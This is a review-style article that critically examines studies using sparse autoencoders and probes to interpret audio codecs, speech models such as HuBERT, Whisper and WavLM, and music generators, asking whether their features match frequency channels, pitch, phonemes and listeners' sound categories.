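Cosme-Clifford also proposes a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged. It passes each output channel through a fixed bank of Gabor filters, short sinusoids that fade in and out. Each filter picks out oscillations near one frequency. A linear map, fitted on 1,000 synthetic harmonic tones, rebuilds the original channels from the filter outputs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. A researcher can then change one frequency bin and decode the result into sound.

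The study describes the filters as improving from 10–35 times the resolution limit to about 1.5–3 times. But the two ranges use different limits, because the Gabor filters set a much coarser one. In hertz, the narrowest filter gets about half as wide in EnCodec and DAC, but wider in Stable Audio.

A test of control gives better support for the method. Cosme-Clifford replaced one tone in a chord with another and checked whether energy fell at the old frequency and rose at the new one. With DAC's Gabor bins, this happened in all 200 chords. With the five original channels that responded most to each tone, it happened in only 60, because their response to a tone depended on which other tones were present. The test excluded chords whose other notes folded onto the relevant bins. It also did not include an SAE, so it is unknown whether sparse features would do better than the raw channels.

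Another test moved the encoding from one note to the other in 1,037 pairs of recorded string notes. Energy shifted to the right pitch in 97.3 per cent of pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the end point is the codec's own encoding of the second note.

The repair shows that a linear method that uses changes over time can recover much of the frequency information in these codecs. Cosme-Clifford chose the bins, so this isn't evidence that the codecs learned frequency channels. Nearly all the tests used synthetic tones, and all of them examined only the encoder's output, so they don't show what happens in earlier layers or in a transformer, such as MusicGen's, that takes the codec's tokens as input.

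### Pitch, loudness and brightness in codec features

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Paek, Zang and colleagues, trains SAEs on two codecs, EnCodec and WavTokenizer, and on the audio autoencoder behind the song generator DiffRhythm. The dictionaries have 2,048 to 16,384 features, and the study used about 31 hours of singing, drums, guitar, piano and Bach chorales.

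The researchers measured the pitch of each moment of sound with a pitch-tracking network, its loudness by average energy, and its timbre by the spectral centroid. The centroid is the average of the sound's frequencies, weighted by their strength, and is a rough measure of brightness. They divided pitch into 66 semitone classes and the other two properties into 20 classes each. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that adds up weighted features, to predict the class.

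| Property | Classes | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% in all three models |
| Loudness | 20 | 56–63% in EnCodec, 17–49% in the others |
| Spectral centroid | 20 | 17–46% in all three models |

Pitch was by far the easiest to predict, even in EnCodec, where Cosme-Clifford found heavy folding. This is another sign that a single vector can carry pitch in its pattern across channels. Some of the labels are doubtful, though. A quarter of the recordings are of drums, for which a pitch label means little. The loudness classes are equal steps of amplitude, but listeners judge loudness more nearly by ratios, which may partly explain the poor loudness scores.

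A linear map from thousands of features also doesn't show a one-to-one match. The pitch probe for the largest dictionary has over a million weights and could succeed even if no single feature were tuned to one pitch, just as a regression can recover two frequency channels from features that mix them. Paek and colleagues did not report how well the best single feature predicts a pitch class. They also did not train the same probes on the codecs' raw vectors, so it is unclear whether the SAE made pitch easier to decode.

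Depending on the settings, between 5 and 45 per cent of EnCodec's features were active at once, compared with 0.8 per cent in the AudioSAE dictionaries. EnCodec's features may therefore not count as sparse, which fits Aparin and colleagues' decision to drop EnCodec.

The probe weights can also be used to edit sound. Paek and colleagues added the weights for the note C5, at increasing strength, to the EnCodec features of a chorale recording. This raised the energy at that pitch and left loudness and timbre largely unchanged. They showed this on examples and gave no error rate. Each edit changes many features together, so it does not show what any single feature does.

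They also followed DiffRhythm as it generated music, starting from noise and refining the whole passage over 32 steps. At each step, they applied the SAE and the probes and measured how far the distribution of pitch, loudness and timbre classes had moved from its starting point towards its final state. Averaged over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre. Loudness was still changing at the end.

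This suggests that DiffRhythm determines its notes before their loudness. But the researchers trained the probes on finished audio and then applied them to partly noisy vectors, where the probes may be less reliable. They also averaged each distribution over the whole passage, so the result covers which notes occur but not when.

Even when a probe can read pitch, the model may not be able to report it. *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 pitch tasks to five models that answer questions about sound. The best model averaged 53.9 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent for a network built to detect notes. On single notes the models ranged from 6 to 92 per cent, and accuracy varied sharply with the notation they had to answer in. Some of these errors may therefore come from how the models put their answers into words.

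### Can one sparse feature represent pitch?

A single feature could represent loudness, because its activation can grow as the sound gets louder. However, Aparin and colleagues scale every activation vector to the same length before passing it to the SAE, which removes any loudness information the layer encodes in vector length.

Pitch is harder to represent. A feature whose activation rose with pitch would work for one note at a time, but if two notes played together and their activations added up, the result would look like a single higher note. Pitch is also partly circular, so musicians and psychologists often picture it as a helix that rises steadily and makes one turn per octave.

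Suppose a network represents the position of a note within the octave as a point on a circle, with 30 degrees for each semitone. Two features are not enough to reach every point, because activations cannot be negative. Three features 120 degrees apart are enough, for example at C, E and G♯. The note D lies at 60 degrees, halfway between C and E, and the network can represent it by activating both equally:

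$$(\cos 0°, \sin 0°) + (\cos 120°, \sin 120°) = (\cos 60°, \sin 60°)$$

In this scheme the "C" feature is active for seven of the twelve notes, from A to D♯. A researcher looking for a C detector would reject this one for poor precision, even though the three features together represent the circle perfectly.

The alternative is tiling, in which each feature covers a small stretch of the circle and neighbouring features may overlap. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) set out the theory of both solutions in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, and call the compact one capture. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a circle or helix, on which a network arranges the values of a continuous quantity. The researchers tested five types of SAE on a language model and found a mixture of capture and tiling that they call dilution, in which many partly redundant features cover the shape.

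One of their examples, calendar years, resembles pitch. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features that responded every ten years, according to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. An SAE on a music model might likewise learn some features for a note's name and others for its octave, but nobody seems to have looked for this pattern.

Features that tile the range of frequencies or pitches could still match human hearing. The ear itself covers the frequency range with overlapping filters, and Bendor and Wang's marmoset neurons each preferred a particular pitch. A better test is whether the features have the same widths as the ear's filters and widen with frequency in the same way, so a comparison should cover a whole family of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that features belonging to the same shape don't always point in similar directions,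 and that grouping them by which ones tend to fire together or exclude each other was more reliable.

If features tile a continuous range, the boundaries between them may be arbitrary, and a second SAE trained on the same layer may divide the range elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why SAE features change from one training run to the next. Aparin and colleagues' results for HuBERT are consistent with this. They trained two SAEs from different random starting points and counted the features in one that had a close counterpart in the other. At layer 1, only 419 of 6,144 features (7 per cent) had one, compared with 4,295 (70 per cent) at layer 10. Their headline figure of over 50 per cent holds only for the late layers. The dictionaries are least repeatable near the input, where frequency channels are most likely to be. Features that never fire might also explain part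 of the low figure at layer 1.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that networks build their representations from a fixed set of elementary features and that larger SAEs recover more of them. In two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. If frequency features in audio models are elementary in this sense, their centre frequencies should stay the same as the dictionary grows. If they are arbitrary divisions of the frequency range, their centres should shift and their widths should shrink. Training SAEs of several sizes on an early HuBERT layer would be enough to test this.

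### Octaves and missing fundamentals

Researchers have tested audio models for sensitivity to octaves, but only in whole representations, not individual features. Grasse and Tata played instrument notes spanning three octaves to five pretrained networks, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MERT, a self-supervised music model. All five represented notes close in pitch as similar, but none represented notes an octave apart as especially similar. In wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, octave similarity emerged after training to transcribe piano music, but not after further self-supervised training on 460 hours of music, mixed with speech.

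Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about two music generators, MusicGen and Jukebox, in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* They averaged each model's activations over a note, reduced the results for 36 notes to three dimensions, and measured how well a helix fitted them. All 92 instruments scored above random points, but random points were easy to beat because each instrument's score was the best over all layers and ten choices of dimensions. Even pure tones beat them in Jukebox (0.62 against 0.37), although Yagi and colleagues say that pure tones do not form a helix.

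The clearest helix in Jukebox came from the Hammond organ, whose main components are octaves apart. Among the artificial sounds, the clearest came from those whose components were all octaves apart. One set had components at half, one, two, four and eight times the note's frequency. Two such notes an octave apart share four of their five components, so a model could place them close together just because their spectra overlap. Pure tones an octave apart share no components, and their helix was weak. The two studies may also disagree partly because Grasse and Tata compared complete representations, in which a helix confined to three dimensions could easily go unnoticed.

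No published study appears to have used octave shifts or missing-fundamental tones to test SAE features in an audio model. Yagi and colleagues' artificial sounds always included the fundamental, and none of the tasks in *PitchBench* removes it. Grasse and Tata cite an earlier network that reproduced the missing-fundamental effect, but its designers trained it to estimate pitch, and the finding is about the whole network.

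The experiment could give misleading results in codecs. In EnCodec at 150 vectors per second, the fourth, fifth and sixth harmonics of a 200 Hz note fold to 50, 100 and 0 Hz, the same values as the first three. A feature might therefore respond to the note without its fundamental because of folding and not because it represents pitch. Bendor and Wang had to rule out a similar artefact, distortion in the cochlea. A 220 Hz note would avoid the problem, since its first six harmonics all fold to different values. Playing the harmonics one at a time would also help expose the artefact, because a feature that depended on folding would probably respond to 800 Hz alone.

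## Do speech-model features match phonemes or phonetic features?

Researchers have rarely examined how a single SAE feature responds to frequency or pitch. The evidence on speech is more direct, because Aparin and colleagues labeled individual features of HuBERT and Whisper with phonemes.

A feature that fires for the /b/ in "bad" could correspond to several units. If it fires for every /b/ and nothing else, it matches a phoneme. If it also fires for /d/ and /g/, it matches a phonetic feature, since all three sounds are voiced plosives. It might instead fire for /b/ only before certain vowels. Single sites in the human superior temporal gyrus mostly respond to groups of similar sounds, so a dictionary that resembled this part of the cortex would contain phonetic features rather than phonemes.

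### The AudioSAE phoneme test

Aparin and colleagues used 1,000 recordings of read speech in which software had marked where each phoneme starts and ends. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In a test set of 1,000 recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. In the last layer, the score was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

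This scoring is lenient because wrong labels cost nothing. About 50 features are active in an average frame. Suppose 20 of them have labels, and each label has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. If these chances are independent, the share of frames that pass is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

These numbers are only illustrative, since Aparin and colleagues do not report how many labelled features are active at once. But their labelling rule also makes a high score easy to reach, because each labelled feature must be right in more than half of its active frames, at least in the first set of recordings. With three active features, each independently right half the time, $1 - 0.5^3$, or about 88 per cent, of frames would pass. With four, 94 per cent would pass.

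An ordinary classifier does almost as well under a stricter rule that allows only one answer per frame. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained a linear probe on HuBERT-base's raw activations to classify the phoneme in each frame. Choosing from 42 categories, it was right 87 per cent of the time in the last layer. The recordings were different, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the SAE made phonemes easier to identify. A fairer test of the SAE would accept only the label of the most active labelled feature, and would be repeated with the labels shuffled among the features.

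The labelling rule also can't distinguish phonemes from phonetic features. A perfect nasal detector would be active for every /m/, /n/ and /ŋ/ (the last sound in "sing") and for nothing else. If 60 per cent of nasal frames contained /n/, the rule would label this detector /n/. A perfect plosive detector whose active frames were divided evenly among the six plosives would get no label, because each plosive would account for only about 17 per cent of them. A dictionary made up entirely of phonetic features could therefore look partly phonemic and partly meaningless.

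### Recognising a vowel and erasing it

Aparin and colleagues also tested how many features carry information about a vowel. They trained a classifier on recordings of five people saying the names of letters, to tell each vowel letter from the others. They ranked HuBERT's SAE features by the difference between each feature's average values for the two classes, relative to the spread within each class.

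When they added features in this order, one or two were enough to recognise a vowel. When they removed features in that order and retrained the classifier each time, they had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, before "A" was almost unrecognisable. The other vowels remained easy to recognise until more than 27 per cent of the dictionary was gone.

These results are compatible because a feature can be enough to identify a vowel without being the only one that can. Some of the remaining features may be near copies of the best one. Many others may carry only weak evidence, which becomes strong when the classifier combines it. Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.2 standard deviations higher for "A" than for another, equally common vowel. With $n$ such features that vary independently, the best achievable accuracy is

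$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives an accuracy of 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, but 100 give 84 per cent and 400 give 98 per cent. A classifier could therefore recognise "A" from hundreds of features that nobody would describe as "A" features. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why 1,152 is not a count of features for "A".

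The number of features that must be removed also depends heavily on the classifier. Removing only 160 to 400 was enough when the classifier had a standard penalty on large weights. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without the penalty, which may keep the classifier from using information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the version without it had more features than training examples and was numerically unstable. The amount of redundancy is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three to seven.

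The survival of the other vowels does not show that the removed features were specific to "A". Redundancy protects the other vowels too, so they may have lost their best features early on and remained recognisable from weaker ones. Aparin and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that there are "some" disentangled features.

The experiment also tested letter names rather than single phonemes. In most English accents, the name of "A" glides from one vowel towards another, and the name of "U" starts with a consonant, as in "you". Some features may have responded to these changes in sound.

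Features in the dictionary carry overlapping information, as many neurons in the brain do. This redundancy makes it harder to demonstrate a one-to-one match by changing a feature. If a researcher switched off a single voicing feature in Whisper and Whisper still transcribed "bad" correctly, the feature might still represent voicing, because other features could take its place.

### Other sparse dictionaries of speech

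Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, looked at broad phonetic classes instead of phonemes. The 4,096-feature SAE used the last layer of a large HuBERT model fine-tuned to transcribe speech. The SAE was trained on about 762,000 frames (about four hours) of TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud, compared with 2,800 hours of audio for AudioSAE.

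Parra selected the ten features whose activation varied most and averaged each one's activation within classes of sounds such as vowels, stops (plosives) and affricates (the first sounds in "church" and "judge"). Four features responded most to affricates. Some others responded more to stops than to vowels, and three responded to every class.

This is weak evidence for phonetic features. Parra examined ten features out of 4,096 and did not compare their selectivity with chance. A class average also can't show whether a feature responds to every sound in the class. English has only two affricates, so a feature that responded to only one would still have a high average for affricates. Parra suggests that some of the features are sensitive to bursts and turbulence, which would make them acoustic detectors rather than phonetic ones.

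Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, asked how many active features a speech recogniser needs. They trained top-k SAEs on HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a relative of HuBERT that also learns to ignore noise. They then trained a recogniser to transcribe speech sounds from the SAE features alone. The error rates below are for two of the models, with dictionaries of 4,608 features.

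| Active features per frame | WavLM | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.50% | 11.42% |
| 64 | 5.19% | 8.39% |
| 128 | 4.77% | 6.71% |
| 256 | 4.67% | 6.40% |

If each frame needed only one phoneme feature, 32 active features should have been enough. The improvement up to 256 suggests that information about speech sounds is spread over many features. It may also occur because an SAE with more active features reconstructs everything more accurately. However, speaker recognition from WavLM worked best with 32 active features, so extra features do not help with every task.

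The SAEs did not consistently make speech sounds easier to recognise. The best sparse version did 10 per cent better than the raw activations for WavLM, but 3 per cent worse for HuBERT and 17 per cent worse for wav2vec 2.0.

Peng, Chen and Hain also estimated how much information the WavLM features carry about the current speech sound by adding up the information in each feature. The totals ranged from roughly 100 to 275 bits, but identifying one of the 39 possible sounds takes at most $\log_2 39$, or about 5.3 bits. The features must therefore repeat the same information many times over. Peng, Chen and Hain treat the features as independent because any two of them share almost no information, but small overlaps among thousands of features can add up to a lot.

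### Phonetic features as directions

A network may represent phonetic features clearly even if no single SAE feature matches them. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, looked for such representations without training a dictionary. The sounds /b/ and /p/ differ in voicing, and so do /d/ and /t/. If voicing has its own direction in the space of activations, adding the difference between /d/ and /t/ to /p/ should give something close to /b/:

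$$r_{b} \approx r_{p} + (r_{d} - r_{t})$$

Here $r$ is the average activation vector over the frames of a sound. Choi and colleagues counted an equation as successful if the calculated vector was more similar to a real /b/ than a random different sound was, but less similar than another real /b/ was. They tested 236 sets of four sounds in TIMIT and 468 sets in recordings of 95 other languages. All three speech models were large versions trained only on English. The table gives the success rate in each model's best layer.

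| Representation | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients | 19% | 19% |
| The same coefficients, with each sound cut out first | 67% | 50% |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

HuBERT adds less to the acoustics than the contrast between 94 and 19 per cent suggests. When Choi and colleagues cut each sound out of the recording before calculating the coefficients, the success rate rose to 67 per cent in English and exceeded HuBERT's in the other languages. They suspect this helps by adjusting the level of each sound separately. A simple description of the sound therefore seems to contain much of the phonetic structure, as it did for the cortical responses recorded by Mesgarani and colleagues.

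The success criterion is also fairly easy to meet. A random different sound is often a vowel or a fricative, which is unlike /b/, whereas /p/ and /d/ already resemble /b/ before any arithmetic. A stricter test would require the calculated vector to be closer to /b/ than either /p/ or /d/ is. Choi and colleagues ran a second test, which compares the differences themselves, such as /b/ minus /p/ with /d/ minus /t/. The speech models again did better than the acoustic descriptions, but this test used only 36 of the English sets. The best layers were usually in the middle of the network instead of at the end.

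Choi and colleagues then changed the strength of a phonetic feature. They calculated a voicing vector by subtracting the average activation for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. They added different multiples of this vector to WavLM's last-layer activations and turned the results back into sound with a vocoder, a network they had trained for this purpose. With /b/, larger multiples made the voicing start earlier and negative ones made it start later. The acoustic effect was gradual, with no sudden switch from voiceless to voiced.

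Seven other vectors, including ones for nasality and lip rounding, also changed the sound in the expected direction. The rounding vector worked on /i/, although English has no rounded version of that vowel. These experiments are better evidence than the arithmetic that the directions correspond to phonetic properties, because the researchers measured the resulting sound. But they used only one vocoder design, which may account for some of the smoothness.

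The voicing direction also varies between pairs of sounds. A voicing vector calculated from a single pair typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) with the full voicing vector. Choi and colleagues attribute this to pairs that differ in more than one phonetic feature. Whatever the reason, an SAE may find several narrower voicing features instead of a general one.

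### Neighbouring sounds in the same frame

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, that one frame also contains information about the sounds before and after it. They took the middle frame of each sound and calculated separate voicing vectors for the previous, current and next sounds, then did the same for seven other phonetic features.

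Vectors for different positions were nearly perpendicular. In WavLM's last layer, for example, the direction for "the previous sound is voiced" overlapped little with the direction for "the current sound is voiced", so one frame can represent both facts separately. The vectors were shorter for sounds farther from the current one, but the same structure was still detectable two sounds away.

The directions also followed the boundaries between sounds. As a recording passed from a voiceless sound to a voiced one, the activations became less similar to the vector for "the next sound is voiced" and more similar to the one for "the current sound is voiced". On average, the two similarities crossed at the boundary phoneticians had marked. A fixed-length window around each frame would not produce this pattern.

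An SAE trained on such activations could learn a feature for "the next sound is nasal", which would fire during the vowel in "ban". The AudioSAE labelling rule would compare this feature only with the phoneme in the current frame. Since many vowels come before nasals, the feature would probably get no label, even if it predicted upcoming nasals perfectly. Researchers can check for such features by also comparing each feature with the previous and next phonemes.

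A feature of this kind is unlikely to match an auditory neuron. Speakers begin to shape the next sound before finishing the current one, so a listener has some early evidence about it. But HuBERT and WavLM also use audio from after the current frame, which the listener has not yet heard. A researcher could separate the two sources by cutting the recording at the end of the vowel. If the feature still fired, it would be using evidence that the listener also has.

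The late layers contain some information about whole words. Huo and Dunbar predicted each frame's activations from its phoneme, subtracted the prediction, and trained a probe to identify the word from what was left. In layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT-base, the probe still identified words accurately. It did worse when they subtracted predictions based on three successive phonemes, but still did better than guessing the most likely word from those three phonemes, which is right about half the time. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for a particular word, and a feature for a short word such as "I" could easily be mistaken for a phoneme feature.

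### Which grain do the features follow?

The evidence for each size of unit is uneven, and it is stronger for the base models than for individual SAE features.

| Possible unit | When a matching feature fires | Evidence in base models | Evidence in SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic feature | For all voiced plosives | Vector arithmetic and graded changes in sound (Choi and colleagues) | A few features that favour affricates or stops (Parra) |
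| Phoneme | For every /b/ | A linear probe with 87% accuracy (Huo and Dunbar) | Majority labels with a lenient score (Aparin and colleagues) |
| Phoneme in context | For /b/ before some vowels only | Separate directions for neighbouring sounds (Choi and colleagues) | One feature for "ba", and vowel features that miss some cases (Aparin and colleagues) |
| Word | Throughout "bad" | Word identity remains after removing phonemes (Huo and Dunbar) | None reported |

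The "ba" feature is a single example, which Aparin and colleagues mention because their automatic method described it as "a man is speaking". They also found features that fire mostly on a particular vowel but not every time it occurs. Such a feature may depend on neighbouring sounds, but could equally depend on the speaker, the stress or the word.

There is a reason to expect an SAE to learn larger units than the directions in its base model. Suppose the activation vector for /b/ is the sum of three phonetic directions:

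$$x = v_{\text{voiced}} + v_{\text{plosive}} + v_{\text{labial}}$$

If a model represents a phoneme as the sum of three phonetic-feature directions, a dictionary of phonetic features needs three active features to reconstruct it, while a dictionary with a feature along the sum needs only one. An SAE limits how many features are active at once, but its dictionary can contain thousands. Using one feature for properties that often occur together leaves more active features for everything else in the frame.

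A phonetic code needs few dictionary entries. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) describes speech sounds with two values for voicing, seven or eight for place of articulation and six or seven for manner, for a total of 15 to 17 entries. English has about 40 phonemes, so there are at most about 1,600 ordered pairs. A dictionary of 6,144 features is large enough to include all of these. So HuBERT could represent phonetic features as directions while its SAE learned mainly phonemes, or phonemes in particular contexts.

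This argument concerns what training should favour, and nobody seems to have tested it on speech. One could test it by training dictionaries of several sizes on the same HuBERT layer and comparing their features. If the argument is right, small dictionaries should contain more general phonetic features, and larger ones should contain more phonemes and combinations of phonemes. Dictionary size would then partly determine whether the features resembled those in the cortex.

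HuBERT's training labels may influence the result too. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) followed HuBERT through training and found that information about phoneme identity moved to the upper-middle layers in the second round. The study attributes this shift to the new labels rather than longer training. Those labels came from 500 clusters, about 12 for each English phoneme, so predicting them can require HuBERT to distinguish variants of the same phoneme. Aparin and colleagues ran their phoneme test only on the last layer, and the middle layers might give different features.

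A good way to measure the size of the units would be to score SAE features as Mesgarani and colleagues scored electrodes, by counting, for each phoneme, how many other phonemes produce a reliably different response. These scores already exist for the cortex, so a researcher could compare the two sets after matching the phonemes and allowing for the much greater noise in the brain recordings.

### Category boundaries from /ba/ to /pa/

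If an experimenter lengthens the voice-onset time of "ba" in small steps, listeners hear "ba" for several steps and then fairly suddenly start to hear "pa". Liberman and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called categorical perception, with speech sounds in 1957.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists three signs of categorical perception. First, listeners' labels change sharply at the boundary between two categories. Second, listeners are better at telling two sounds apart near the boundary, by more than their labels alone would predict. Third, two sounds on opposite sides of the boundary are further apart in the listener's internal representation than two equally spaced sounds on the same side. The first two signs are measured from listeners' responses, which an SAE feature doesn't produce, so a researcher would mainly look for the third by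 comparing how much the feature's activation changes from each sound to the next.

No published study appears to have tested SAE features from an audio model for categorical perception. In such a test, the researcher changes a sound in equal steps and measures the model's activations, which could jump at a category boundary. Choi and colleagues instead changed WavLM's activations in equal steps and measured the sound that came out, so the graded voicing they found doesn't show whether the activations would jump.

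A few studies have run such tests on whole representations. *Sylber* (2024) introduces a model that represents speech in syllable-sized units, and compares it with HuBERT on artificial series of sounds that run from one word to another differing in a consonant. Two categories were enough to describe Sylber's representation of a series, whereas HuBERT's needed several. HuBERT therefore seems less categorical than a listener, at least in its complete activation vectors. One of its SAE features could still be categorical, because features that change gradually would hide it in the complete vector.

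Where listeners hear the boundary between two sounds also depends on their language and on the surrounding sounds. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) used experiments of this kind to test whether wav2vec 2.0's representation of an ambiguous sound reflects which sound sequences the language allows. The same design would work for SAE features.

The SAE itself can create a false boundary. Suppose the encoder's output for a voicing feature falls steadily over five sounds, and the rule for discarding small values removes everything below 0.5:

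| Sound | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After the cut | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The activation drops by 0.6 between the third and fourth sounds, although the underlying value changes by only 0.2 at each step. Researchers should therefore also examine the values before the cutoff is applied, and check that the jump occurs at the voice-onset time where listeners switch from "ba" to "pa". They should also sum the activation over the whole syllable. HuBERT produces only one vector every 20 milliseconds, so a small change in voice-onset time may affect how long a feature stays active rather than how strongly it activates.

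Adding series from /da/ to /ta/ and from /ga/ to /ka/ to the same experiment could help determine whether a model feature matches a phoneme or a phonetic feature. A feature for /b/ should change only in the series from /ba/ to /pa/, while a general voicing feature should change in all three.

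## Do features for instruments, voices and sound events match listeners' categories?

Linguists broadly agree on a list of English phonemes, so a researcher can score a feature against every entry. Listeners also recognise harpsichords, laughter and barking dogs, but there is no comparable list for these sounds. People have learned names for most of these categories, but listening experiments and neural recordings have not established them as units of hearing. A feature that fires for every harpsichord would match a category that listeners use, which is a weaker result than matching a unit of hearing.

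### Music features in MusicGen

Singh and colleagues looked for musical categories without choosing them in advance. They fed about 160,000 music clips, most around ten seconds long, to the small and large MusicGen models and trained 40 SAEs on the activations. Of the SAEs' roughly 1.1 million features, 4,697 (0.4 per cent) passed a filter meant to keep the interpretable ones. About half of these, 2,344, came from a single SAE on layer 2 of the large model, and only 170 came from the small model.

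Singh and colleagues described each feature from the ten clips where its average activation was highest. Some features fit familiar categories, such as one that responded to taiko and other low-pitched drums, and one that responded to baroque harpsichord and similar-sounding baroque string music. Others have no standard name, such as a feature for single sustained notes on various instruments and one for bell-like tones that beat, or waver in strength. They picked and named these examples by hand, which shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

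The features without a standard name may be closer to auditory units than the harpsichord feature is. Beating, which occurs when two components of a sound are a few hertz apart, is a form of temporal modulation, to which many auditory neurons are tuned. The "bell" feature might therefore detect modulation and fire for bells because bells beat. Playing pure tones at 1,000 and 1,005 Hz together would test this, since they beat five times a second but sound little like a bell. Raising the pitch of a taiko recording would help show whether the taiko feature responds to the drum or just to low frequencies.

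Separate SAEs sometimes found nearly the same feature. At layer 36 of the large model, three of the four dictionaries had a feature for distorted rock. The feature is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run, though it could still be responding to an acoustic property that distorted guitars happen to have.

### What the filter and the averaging removed

Singh and colleagues discarded features that were active in fewer than 1 per cent of tracks or more than 25 per cent. They considered the very common ones too diffuse to interpret. But a feature counted as active in a track if it fired in even one frame, and a ten-second clip has 500 frames. If a feature fires at random in one frame in a thousand, the share of clips in which it is active is

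$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

The filter would remove this feature even though it is almost always inactive. Real activations tend to come in runs, which lowers the share, but the filter would still very probably remove general auditory units. A frequency channel at 1 kHz would respond at some point in nearly every piece of music, and so would a feature for loudness or for the start of a note. The filter is more likely to keep features for genres and instruments, which are present in some tracks and absent from others. The lack of frequency channels among the 4,697 features is therefore not evidence that MusicGen lacks them.

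Averaging over a whole track also hides timing. Suppose one feature fires when a drumstick strikes and another fires while the drum rings afterwards. Both would have high averages in the same taiko recordings and would probably get the same label. Yet how abruptly a sound begins is one of the two best-supported dimensions of timbre. A researcher could recover the timing from the frame-by-frame activations without training anything new.

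### What the listeners judged

Singh and colleagues asked 80 people to judge the labels. Each person heard three clips for each of ten features and chose the best of several labels. Half of the participants saw labels from Essentia, a set of music classifiers with fixed tags, and the rest saw labels from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia labels and 3.19 for Gemini's.

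These ratings measure how well the best available label fits, not whether the clips belong together. Participants could write their own label, but the choices did not include "none of these". Three pop songs picked at random might also share a label such as "energetic", so the test needed a control with random clips.

The researchers also tried to steer the large model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They measured the effect with CLAP, a network that places similar sounds and written descriptions close together in a common space. For 268 of 1,071 features (25 per cent), steering moved the music closer in that space to the clips that activated the feature most.

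Ten people then took a listening test. In each trial, they heard an example of the target and matched it to one of three clips: one steered with the feature, one steered by the same amount in a random direction, and one not steered. They chose the feature-steered clip in 66 of 100 trials and each of the others in 17, whereas guessing would give about 33 each. This is good evidence that some features have an audible effect on the music. However, the test used only the 50 features that had worked best according to CLAP, about 5 per cent of those tried. It also doesn't show which property the listeners matched, since a clip might resemble a taiko recording because it is low and loud.

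### Laughter, whispering and animal sounds

Aparin and colleagues instead started with labels and searched HuBERT and Whisper for features that detected the labelled sounds. HuBERT had features for whispering in layers 1 to 5, including one in layer 4 with an F1 of 0.6. Both models had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. They found no reliable feature for animal sounds or breathing.

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.6 means that the feature misses 40 per cent of the whispering and that 40 per cent of its detections are wrong. The vocal folds do not vibrate in a whisper, so the feature may respond to noisy, unvoiced sound in general. Its position in the early layers would fit this explanation. Testing the feature on long /s/ and /h/ sounds would help to check it.

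Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models represent animal sounds and breathing in a distributed way, but the labels may simply be too broad. Suppose 30 per cent of the animal recordings are of barking dogs, and a feature detects barking perfectly. For the label "animal sounds", its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

The search requires an F1 above 0.5, so it would reject this feature. The automatic descriptions in the same study include "birds chirping", so narrower animal features may well exist. A listener who heard barking would be more likely to say "dog" than "animal". An accurate breathing feature could look imprecise because speakers breathe audibly in many recordings that have no breathing label.

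### Speech features and music features by layer

Aparin and colleagues also sorted features by whether they fire most often for speech, music or other sounds. When they counted the clips in which a feature fires at least once, music features made up roughly 20–28 per cent of Whisper's features, peaking around layer 5. Speech features peaked at about 13 per cent in the middle layers and fell to a few per cent by layer 7. When they counted frames instead, the share of speech features in Whisper rose from about 2 per cent at layer 6 to 3.5 per cent at layer 7. Features specific to other sounds were rare in Whisper and nearly absent from HuBERT, because most features that fired for those sounds also fired for music.

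It would be surprising if a speech recogniser really had more features for music than for speech. The SAEs' training mixture was 45 per cent music, which may partly explain this result. The clip measure also depends on clip length. A feature that fires at random in one frame in a thousand would be active in 22 per cent of five-second clips but 78 per cent of 30-second ones. If the music clips were that much longer than the speech clips, this feature would count as a music feature despite having no preference for music.

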